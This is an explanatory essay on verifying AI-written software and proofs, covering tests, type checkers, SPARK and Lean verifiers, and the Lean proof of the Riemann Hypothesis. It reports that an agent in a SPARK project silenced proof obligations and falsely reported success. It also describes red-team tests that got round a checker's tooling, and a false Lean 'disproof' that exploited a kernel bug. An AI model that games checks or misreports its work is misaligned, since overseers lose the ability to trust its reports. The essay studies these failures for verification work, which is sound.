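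Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, which is only partly fair. No person read all of it, but two separate instances of Claude reviewed each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original. The AI reviewers found memory errors in code that had already compiled, so it is impossible to know how well the port would have gone with tests alone. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on the new version, found that it behaved better than the old one under Prisma's own conditions, but said the translated code still needed review.

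### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Bun's tests existed before the port began. A user who asks an AI for a new program usually has no such suite, and often asks the AI to write the tests too. If the AI wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write a function with that mistake and then a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year. The test passes because both contain the same mistake, and it would reject a correct function.

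An independent tester can catch misunderstandings that a programmer would repeat in their own tests. Suppose a programmer misunderstands one request in ten, and a tester who works separately makes the same mistake in one in ten of those cases. The error then gets past both once in a hundred requests. If one author writes both the code and the tests, and always repeats the misunderstanding in the tests, it gets through once in ten requests. Real cases probably fall in between, since separate people can share a misconception and a single author may notice a mistake while writing a test.

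An AI can also produce tests by running its own program and recording the outputs as the expected answers. These tests can reveal whether a future change alters the program's behaviour, but they provide no evidence that the present behaviour is right.

The SWE-bench studies don't measure this problem, because their tests came from the projects' developers and the models never saw them. METR also told its maintainers to ignore whether a patch included tests. So the studies' false-pass rates may not apply when a model tests its own code, and the rates in that case may well be higher.

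One remedy is to have different instances of a model write the code and check it. Sumner gave the reviewing instances of Claude only the changed code, without the reasoning of the instance that wrote it, and told them to assume that the code was wrong. This prevents the writer's faulty reasoning from misleading the reviewer, but every instance would still share any false belief that the model acquired in training. A different model may help, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

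It is usually better to get a test's expected answers from a source other than the AI. The AI can still suggest inputs, while an official table or an older program supplies the answers. For Bun, that source was Node.js, an older program that does much the same job. In *Bun 1.4* (2026), Jarred, Ciro and colleagues report adding 1,517 tests from the Node.js suite, whose writers were not trying to show that Bun worked.

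When there is no outside source, a person can read the tests instead of the code. A list of years with the expected answers is much easier to check than a program, and someone who can't program may still spot that the answer for 1900 is wrong. The reader also has to look for missing cases. It helps to write a few examples before seeing the AI's work, because afterwards it is easy to accept the AI's choice of examples as complete.

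### When tests can replace reading the code

No single score shows that a suite is strong enough for people to stop reading the code line by line. The following signs together make a reasonable case:

- The expected answers come from a standard, an earlier version or someone who understands the request, and the author of the code can't change them.
- The tests check behaviour that users can observe, so that they accept a correct program whatever its internal design.
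- The suite kills most mutants in the important parts of the program, and someone has looked at the survivors.
- The whole suite runs on the version that users will receive, and someone has confirmed that no tests were missing from the run.
- Few serious bugs have reached users while the suite was passing, and the team has added a test for each one.
- Any remaining errors would be easy to notice and cheap to undo.

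Bun had some of these advantages. Its tests were independent of the new code, and the team could try the Rust version for three months before the stable release. Bun's record of past bugs was a weakness, as Kelley argues. That record continues to grow. Version 1.4.1 introduced an error that could make Bun produce programs that ran but calculated wrong values. Version 1.4.2 fixed the error and added a test for it.

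Tests are most likely to be sufficient for translations and other rewrites, where the old program already defines the right behaviour. With a new feature, the test suite is usually as new as the code, so nobody has had time to find out what it misses. In that case, someone should read at least the parts of the code where a mistake could expose private data, lose money or destroy files.

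## Type checkers and program verifiers

Type checkers and program verifiers examine a program's text without running it, a method called *static analysis*. This lets them establish a property for every possible input, whereas a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody chose. The property can be as simple as never adding a number to a name, or as thorough as a complete description of what the program should do.

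### What a type checker proves

A *type* is a label for a kind of data, such as a number, a piece of text or a bank account, and it determines what a program may do with that data. Suppose a bank's software has a function `transfer(from, to, amount)` that takes two accounts and a number of cents. If any line of the program gives it a customer's name in place of an account, the type checker rejects the program, even if that line runs only once a year and no test reaches it. Passing the type check is therefore a small proof that `transfer` will never receive a name where it needs an account.

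Suppose Alice owes Bob five dollars, and an AI writes `transfer(bob, alice, 5)`. The accounts are in the wrong order, and the amount is in dollars instead of cents. If the program treats all amounts as plain numbers, the type checker accepts the call and Bob pays Alice five cents. If the programmer has defined dollars and cents as separate types and labelled the 5 as dollars, the checker rejects the call until someone converts the amount to 500 cents. It still doesn't catch the swapped accounts, because both have the same type. Separate types for payers and payees would not help much. The same account can pay one day and receive the next, so somebody would have to choose the label for each transfer and could choose wrongly.

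Most languages also let programmers switch the checking off. An unchecked *cast* relabels a value as another type. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, the label `any` turns off most checks on a value. In Rust, an `unsafe` block allows memory operations that the compiler cannot check. Programmers sometimes need these escape hatches, for example to handle data that arrives from another program. But a mistake in one can cause errors well beyond the line that uses it. If a cast labels five dollars as cents, every later function that receives the value treats it as five cents, and the checker reports no error. A passing check is therefore reliable only if every escape hatch is used correctly. Searching the code for them takes seconds and shows a reviewer where to look.

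### How many errors types catch

In *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), Gao, Bird and Barr measured how many real bugs a type checker would have caught. They took bugs that JavaScript developers had fixed, went back to the code just before each fix, and added types by hand. They then ran two type checkers, TypeScript and Flow, to see whether either reported an error. The data cover 400 bugs and are linked in *On the Effectiveness of Static Typing in Detecting Public Bugs* (jpluimers, 2019). Gao and colleagues' central finding is that type checking would have caught 15% of the bugs.

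Type checking would have missed about 85% of the bugs that Gao and colleagues studied. They consider their estimate of its benefit conservative, because all these bugs had already passed testing and review, and types would also have caught mistakes that the developers found and fixed earlier. The study predates AI-written code, which may contain a different mix of errors.

Type checking can also guide an AI while it writes code. A language model writes code a small piece at a time, and *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that rules out any piece that could not lead to a correctly typed program. On TypeScript tasks, this more than halved compilation errors and consistently increased the share of programs that worked. Because the method already applies the type check during writing, running the same check afterwards provides no further evidence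 that the code is right.

### Stating what a program should do

Some static analysers look for one kind of fault that ordinary types miss. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, recalls working on GPUVerify, which checks graphics processor programs for *data races*, in which two parts of a program use the same memory in no fixed order and at least one of them changes it. An analyser that must never miss a fault often has to simplify the program in a way that allows behaviour impossible in the real one, which causes false alarms. Donaldson later moved mainly to fuzzing, which provides no guarantee but found real bugs in software with millions of lines of code.

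A *program verifier* is more general than a type checker. The programmer writes a specification, and the verifier tries to prove that the program meets it on every input. A *precondition* is what must be true when a function starts, and a *postcondition* is what must be true when it finishes. A function that pays a bill could have the postcondition that the customer's balance falls by the price and the shop's balance rises by the same amount. The verifier would reject code that swapped the two accounts. It would also reject the correct code until the programmer added the precondition that the accounts differ, because if the customer and the shop shared one account, the balance would not change.

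A verifier needs more help with loops, because a loop can repeat any number of times. The following function finds the largest number in a list, counting positions from 0.

```
largest(list):
    best = list[0]
    i = 1
    while i < length(list):
        if list[i] > best:
            best = list[i]
        i = i + 1
    return best
```

The precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the answer is at least as large as every number in the list and is itself one of those numbers. The programmer also supplies a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every repetition. Here it is that `i` lies between 1 and the length of the list, and `best` is the largest of the first `i` numbers. The verifier turns all this into *proof obligations*, statements that it has to prove:

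1. The invariant is true at the start, when `best` is the only number examined so far.
2. If the invariant is true and the loop repeats once more, it is still true.
3. When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the list, so `best` is the largest number in the whole list.
4. The function never reads a position outside the list.

The verifier passes each obligation to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that would make the obligation false. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the obligation holds for every list. Suppose an AI had written `i < length(list) - 1`, which makes the loop skip the last number. A test on the list 7, 3, 5 would pass, but the verifier could not prove the third obligation, and the list 1, 2 is a counterexample. The postcondition also has to be complete. If it did not require the answer to be in the list, a function that returned the largest number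 plus one would pass verification.

The verifiers for SPARK, a restricted version of Ada, and Dafny, a language designed for verification, work this way, as does Verus, which verifies Rust programs. In Lean, a person or an AI usually writes the proof and the kernel checks it. Solvers can run out of time on true statements, and small changes can affect whether they succeed. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon Web Services that verified Dafny code stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits, and that this sometimes delayed releases.

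### Layers of checks in SPARK

Writing specifications, invariants and proofs used to take experts so long that few projects attempted it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, most of which AI agents wrote and verified. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs for them. SPARK's verifier proved all 49,280 obligations.

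For some basic components, such as AES encryption, those proofs show that the code computes the right result. For the communication protocols and the encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, they mostly rule out failures such as reading outside a list. A program can avoid all such failures and still compute the wrong thing, so Philipp added other checks.

| Check | What it establishes | What it did in this project |
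|---|---|---|
| Proof | The code meets its specification on every input | Excluded memory errors and similar failures |
| Known-answer tests | The output matches published answers for particular inputs | Exposed an encoder that worked only for the smallest security setting |
| Interoperability tests | The program works with independently written software | Exposed a key with two components in the wrong order |
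| Timing checks | No measured link between running time and secret data | Covered a kind of leak that proofs about output miss |
| Human review | The specification and the proof attempt are honest | Exposed obligations that an agent had silenced |

The misordered key was in the project's version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The agent had swapped two of the values that go into each encryption key. Every obligation passed, and so did the opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent's program had been tested only against another copy of itself, both copies would have made the same mistake and the test would probably have passed.

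One agent also cheated when it could not prove some obligations. It used an instruction that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade this use of the instruction. An agent later used a setting to exclude pieces of code from verification. Philipp could not ban the setting, because code that handles network connections needs it.

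The saving in labour appears large, though the evidence is thin. One of the encryption schemes took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold reduction but describes this single comparison as illustrative.

### When an AI writes the specification

Security protocols have published standards that a reviewer can compare with the specification, but most software has only a loose description of what somebody wants. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied this second case by building formal specifications for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports described in the previous section.

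For each problem, AI agents wrote a specification and translated the developers' fix into a language that a verifier could check. The fixed version had to meet the specification, and the original faulty version had to fail it. Where a fix relied on existing functions that the agents did not verify, they wrote assumptions about those functions and tested the assumptions against the real code. In one problem, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification has the same two parts as the postcondition for `largest`. Every point must lie within the plot's bounds, and each side of the bounds must touch a point.

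Ma and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to solve the problems with different kinds of help. The table gives the share of its patches that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The ranges cover three verifiers.

| Help given to the AI | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| Where in the code to make the change | 88.2% |
| A verifier, with the AI writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
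| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

Correct specifications clearly helped, but the agents that wrote them had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues checked that the specifications did not reveal the fix, though a specification can still settle questions that the bug report left open. New problems also do not come with a specification already written.

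When the AI had to write the specification itself, it did no better with a verifier than without one. In a separate trial, AI auditors approved only 56% of its specifications on average. The most common fault, found in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the required behaviour.

Ma and colleagues also report that verification catches what tests miss, but their main figure for this comes from more tests. AI auditors looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. The share of problems counted as solved fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, a drop of 134 problems, or nearly a third of the patches that had passed. Some of those differences may be harmless, as in the earlier study of SWE-bench patches. The proofs also apply to translations of the patches, and AI judges decided whether each translation matched the Python code.

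### Checking the verifier

The verifier and its solver belong to the trusted base. Certificates, like those of the certifying algorithms described earlier, remove the need to trust a solver's report that no counterexample exists. Suppose a solver reports that these four statements cannot all be true: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". The certificate can have two steps. The first shows that x must be true, because if x were false, the first two statements would require y to be both true and false. The second shows that if x is true, the last two statements require the same contradiction. A checker can follow these steps without searching.

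Philipp applied this idea to Verus in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026). AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote programs that check a solver's certificates, along with proofs that these checkers are sound. A person reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. The system was then supposed to stop the agents that wrote the checkers from changing the specifications.

The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers that Verus needed to verify 20 packages of code, and took about as long as Verus itself. The packages were the three checkers and 17 small examples from the same project, so the result does not show how well the method would work on other people's software. The work also revealed that several solvers, including Z3, which Verus uses, wrongly reported that solvable problems had no solution, though none of these errors affected the certified answers.

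Philipp also tested the system with deliberate defects. The checkers rejected every false proof, but the tools around them failed in six ways. One tool blocked agents from changing a specification through a text editor but not through typed commands. In another case, an altered output function could print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected. After Philipp fixed these gaps, the tools blocked the same attacks, but new ones might still succeed. Some attacks would meet the specification. For example, a checker could secretly copy its input elsewhere. Only a person reviewing the specification could be expected to notice that it allowed this.

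### The lean-zip case

zlib is a compression library that a great deal of software uses. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, a developer at the organisation behind Lean, had Claude write a version in Lean and prove properties of it. Liang (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 AI sessions over two months. The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gibibyte, compressing and then decompressing returns exactly the original. The result, lean-zip, also passed zlib's existing tests, according to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*.

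In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published in April, the blogger kirancodes described trying to break lean-zip. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know anyone had verified the code, then had Claude attack it with fuzzers. In more than 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two other faults.

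One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had written any theorems. A 156-byte file could list the size of its contents as several exabytes. The program tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. The main theorem could not have prevented this, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. It also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged both when compressing and when decompressing would satisfy it.

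The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. For the largest values of n, this sum exceeded the largest number the computer could represent and wrapped around to about 23. The program then tried to read far more data into that space than it could hold, an error attackers can sometimes exploit. The proof had assumed the runtime was correct. Lean's developers fixed the fault in version 4.29.1, on 14 April (Lean, 2026). The fault did not involve the kernel, although developers fixed a separate bug there in July (Openwall, 2026).

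Commenters on Hacker News objected to the report's title because the proven code had no bug. Others replied that users run the whole program and do not care which part crashes. Both are right, but about different claims. The theorem was true of the code it covered, but nobody had proved the broader claim that the program was safe to run.

### Whether verification will become routine

seL4, the core of an operating system, was for years a leading example of verified software and of why there was so little of it. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, it had 8,700 lines of code in 2009, and verifying them took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a day's work for each line of code. For most software, bugs cost less than that.

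Kleppmann expects AI to change this and make verification mainstream, because language models are getting good at writing proofs and a proof checker rejects the bad ones. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, agrees and expects writing specifications to become the core of engineering. He has an interest in the outcome, but the SPARK project and lean-zip both support the claim that proofs are becoming much easier to produce. This should also make verified software easier to maintain. Donaldson notes that one new feature in seL4 took about a person-year to reverify, and sees growing evidence that AI can repair proofs after a change.

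In both forecasts, somebody still has to get the specification right. Kleppmann argues this is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. That is probably true for an expert, but Donaldson has found specifications harder to write than advocates of verification suggest, and the SWE-Proof results show that a strong model often leaves out part of the problem. As a shortcut, de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that a faster version always gives the same answers. Like testing against an older program, this suits rewrites better than new features.

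For most AI-written code, the practical choice is to use a type checker everywhere, since it takes little effort, and to save full verification for parts where errors would do serious damage and a standard or simple reference program already exists. A reviewer of verified code should read the specification, look for places where the verifier was told to accept something without proof, and check which parts of the program the proof doesn't cover.

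## Proof assistants and proofs no one has read

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* recounts how Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify software. Mathematicians soon adopted it for their own proofs. Users may notice when a verified program fails, but a theorem usually has no such test, so if nobody reads its proof, confidence in it depends on the checker and the formal statement. In November 2026, Lean's developers declared full confidence in a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, although no person had read it in full.

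### How Lean checks a proof

If two statements p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In Lean, where `∧` means "and", this fact and its proof look like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement to be proved, that "q and p" follows from "p and q". The assumed proof of "p and q" is named `h`. The other three lines are the proof. `constructor` splits the goal into two parts, q and p. The next line proves q with the right half of `h`, and the last line proves p with the left half.

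The kernel never sees these lines. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes two levels in Lean. A large program, the *elaborator*, translates what a person or an AI has written into a much smaller language, and the kernel checks the translation. Here the translation is essentially `And.intro h.right h.left`. The kernel treats each statement as a type and each proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a kind of type checking:

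1. `h` is a proof of "p and q", so `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p.
2. `And.intro` combines a proof of one statement with a proof of another into a proof that both are true, in that order.
3. The whole expression is therefore a proof of "q and p", which matches the statement.

If the last two lines were swapped, `And.intro` would receive a proof of p where it needed a proof of q, and Lean would reject the theorem. Longer proofs work the same way, but they use thousands of earlier theorems as well as basic rules like `And.intro`. A mistake by the AI or the elaborator can produce a faulty expression, but a correct kernel will reject it.

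Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for any missing proof. If the last line of the example were `· sorry`, Lean would give a warning but still let other theorems use `swap`. This is useful for planning. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that a mathematician can set the architecture of a project while people around the world "fill the holes". But an AI can leave a hole too, and a warning is easy to miss among thousands of files.

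An *axiom audit* finds these holes. The command `#print axioms` traces everything a theorem depends on and lists the axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof. For `swap` the list is empty. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three standard axioms. Roughly, they let a proof treat equivalent statements as equal, treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them, and pick an object from any collection that has at least one. If the theorem or anything it depends on uses `sorry`, the list also includes `sorryAx`.

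The audit also exposes the less obvious trick of declaring the desired result as an axiom. Someone could "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis this way in one line, without using `sorry`, but the new axiom would appear in the list. A lecture in Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use the audit to distinguish finished proofs from conditional ones. The audit doesn't show whether a theorem means what its name suggests.

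### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. The inputs at which it equals zero determine much about how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros are −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, with no paper. The code also proved the generalised Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which include the zeta function. Alpöge wrote that he was publishing the argument before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge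 solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The note said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that three days later Alpöge said this had been a joke and apologised. Anthropic floated on the stock market that week, so it had an interest in good news. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, but it left outsiders with little reason to trust the result and no manuscript to referee, so they had to check the code.

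### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who had looked through OpenAI's October manuscripts, had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. As Torres summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), they are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four in Alpöge's favour.

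The formal statement was the easiest part to settle, because Alpöge had not written it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under this definition, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it normally has none. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official copies. They matched byte for byte, so nobody had altered the definition.

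All 175,187 of Alpöge's files, which Lean calls modules, compiled without errors. Dozens of people repeated this and obtained the same exported proof. The axiom audit showed that the five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which ruled out a hidden `sorry`.

Code can compile and still prove the wrong theorem. An author could define something trivial, name it `RiemannHypothesis` and prove that, and a reader who saw only the last line would not notice. To rule this out, members of the Lean community wrote a separate *challenge file* that imports only Mathlib and contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A tool called Comparator checked that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in the challenge file. Another checker, con-leche, made the same comparison using separately written code and got the same result.

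Comparator's verdict also depends on assumptions. According to its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, the user must not have compiled the untrusted file beforehand, because code in that file might have changed the challenge. The sandbox that confines the untrusted code must also work, and the kernel must be correct.

For the fourth question, the checkers used an export of the finished proof, a data file of about 62 gigabytes. Lean files can run code of their own while they compile, and a hostile file could use this to interfere with Lean. The export contains only the proof, so there is nothing in it to run. Sutherland's page records these results on the evening of 20 November:

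| Checker | What distinguishes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The official version | Accepted every module |
| nanoda | Independently written in the language Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after a rerun |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |

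lean4lean needed the rerun because five modules had exceeded its default limit on the number of steps. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. These were not rejections, though someone who looked only for a pass might have read them that way. Newer versions handled it, and the communities' statement the next day lists both checkers among those that had accepted the proof.

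In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. It covered compilation, the axiom audit, a replay through Lean's kernel and a run of nanoda, and all four finished without errors on 21 November.

Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose proof they were checking. This is less circular than it might seem, because Claude Code only had to start the checking programs and record their results, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the work. The case for accepting the proof would be much weaker if one person had run the checks privately.

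Most AI-written proofs get far less attention. Buzzard noted in his post that, for many of OpenAI's October results, nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions. "Checked in Lean" can therefore mean no more than that the author's own files compiled.

### The shorter proof

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, a reduction of more than 99%. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Both versions prove the same five theorems as the original. Alpöge had acknowledged that his code contained many unnecessary developments.

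Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition a day later. All 794 modules compiled with the same three axioms, and Comparator confirmed the statements. Its strictest mode then ran six kernels on the proof, and all of them accepted it after five hours in total. Rubinstein's computers did not allow Comparator's sandbox, so this run did not use it, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

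The rewrite follows the original development, so it is not a second proof, but a person could conceivably inspect it. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need about 46 years to read the original and 11 weeks to read the rewrite. Automatic checking also made the rewriting much safer. Claude could delete or replace almost anything, because the kernel would reject the proof if a necessary step was missing.

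### Understanding the proof

A reader could follow every line of the compact edition and still not know why the theorem is true. Each of the three lines in the `swap` proof is easy to explain, but a reader can't tell from 76,000 such lines which ideas matter. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician and Fields Medalist James Maynard was "super excited" about the result but noted that no human yet fully understood it.

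Rubinstein has been writing an explanation for the zeta function with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page draft of 22 November deduces the Riemann Hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates from published theorems, for suitably chosen primes, but reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code already covers these steps, so the gaps are in the explanation, not the proof.

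Other expositions are much longer. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports one of 1,687 pages and another of 1,155. AI did much of the writing, and by the start of December nobody had independently reviewed either in full. Readers have to check that the prose matches the Lean proof, because the kernel checks only the Lean proof. The next section covers a claimed Navier–Stokes result in which critics say the prose and the Lean proof differ.

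The same article describes an extension of the method to Dedekind zeta functions, which play a similar role for other number systems. The company Axiom Math announced the extension on 29 November. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly three external axioms. These are in addition to the three axioms behind Alpöge's proof, which are part of Lean's ordinary logic. The external axioms represent published theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean, and somebody still has to confirm that each one matches the theorem it cites. Until then, the result is conditional on the three axioms identified in the audit.

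The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has a slower procedure. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. In December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era".

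### Bugs in the kernel

How far a kernel can be trusted depends partly on how often people find bugs in it. For years they found very few. In 2026, AI models became good at looking for bugs, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Joachim Breitner works on Lean and wrote con-leche.

Patrick Hulin found one of these bugs with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. It had little practical effect because an attacker could exploit it only with hostile code running in the same process as the kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), such code already had more direct ways of making Lean accept a bad proof. People who used Comparator were not at risk.

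The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, with no `sorry` in it. The conjecture, which is still open, is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and that the "disproof" used this omission.

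Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's files to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to prove any statement. The developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report. They described the problem as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic.

The "disproof" had also passed a version of nanoda, the main independent checker, that was a week out of date. nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the false proof relied on both flaws. nanoda's developers had already fixed the nanoda bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

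Hindustan Times argues for using several kernels because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Kumar's files show that this is not enough when someone is trying to deceive the checkers, because they can exploit a different bug in each. Not every checker is fully independent, either. lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had carried over that part of the design. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator did not help either. A second kernel was still useful, since an up-to-date copy of nanoda rejected the "disproof".

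False proofs can also pass without a kernel bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up text. Alpöge's files were compiled with the same version, so successful compilation alone would have been weaker evidence than it appeared. This is another reason it matters that other programs checked the exported proof.

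### A checker with its own proof

Lean's developers responded by encouraging more checkers and simplifying the logic that each one has to implement. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, now has 36 checkers. Comparator gained the strict mode that Rubinstein used, which runs several kernels at once. But running several checkers still provides no guarantee, since each might have bugs, and Breitner thought the real solution was a checker that had itself been proved sound.

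lean4lean had been heading towards this for years. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that it can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel, but describes the proof of its soundness as work in progress. At the end of July, Breitner began a different approach, with Claude writing code to his design.

Breitner's first attempt resembled the certifying algorithms described earlier. It interpreted every Lean expression as a set. Whenever the checker assigned a type to an expression, it also had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set, and whenever it treated two expressions as equal, it had to prove that they stood for the same set. A false statement corresponds to the empty set, so it has no proof. The program could handle a large part of Mathlib, but justifying every step made it too slow, and he abandoned it.

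con-leche, which followed, avoids most of that cost. It comes with a general proof, covering every possible input, that it cannot accept a false theorem. This also answers a worry that additional kernels could not. If Lean's logic itself contained a contradiction, every correctly written kernel would have the same problem, however many there were. con-leche's proof excludes that, provided that set theory is consistent. Most mathematicians already rely on set theory, so this adds little to what they have to trust.

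Users still have to trust some software. con-leche is a compiled Lean program, so it depends on supporting code like the runtime that failed in the lean-zip case, and another program has to check con-leche's own proof. An error in these parts would have to happen to let a false theorem through, and nanoda and the other kernels would also have to miss it. That seems extremely unlikely for a proof whose author was not trying to exploit such errors.

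Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug instead if it found the work too hard. Breitner writes that he had not yet seen an agent try this in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is one developer's experience, though he is well placed to hear of cases.

Agents have taken shortcuts that are easier than exploiting an unknown bug. The agent in the SPARK project, for example, silenced its proof obligations. In Lean, an axiom audit would expose the equivalent in seconds.

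### Whether proof is a social process

The dispute over whether machine checking can replace human readers is much older than Lean. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians believe theorems because colleagues read the proofs, discuss them, use the results and connect them to other work, which tends to expose mistakes. Their belief does not depend on someone having written out every logical step, which almost nobody does. They concluded that proofs of program correctness could not earn the same confidence, because they are so long and dull that nobody will read or discuss them.

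The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that a vote can't settle which. Edsger Dijkstra had already dismissed an earlier version of the paper as a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer accepted much of the paper's conclusion for a different reason: he thought a proof can establish facts about an abstract program but cannot guarantee what a physical machine will do.

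In the Riemann case, specialists became confident within a day in an extremely long and almost unreadable proof, which suggests that people can trust a proof no one has read. Having people read a long proof often works less well. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the familiar way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. Xataka recounts that twelve referees spent four years on it and were still only "99%" sure. Hales turned to a machine check, which took until 2014.

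On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician, posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems in the proof after checking it with AI models. Expert reading had not revealed those problems, at least by then.

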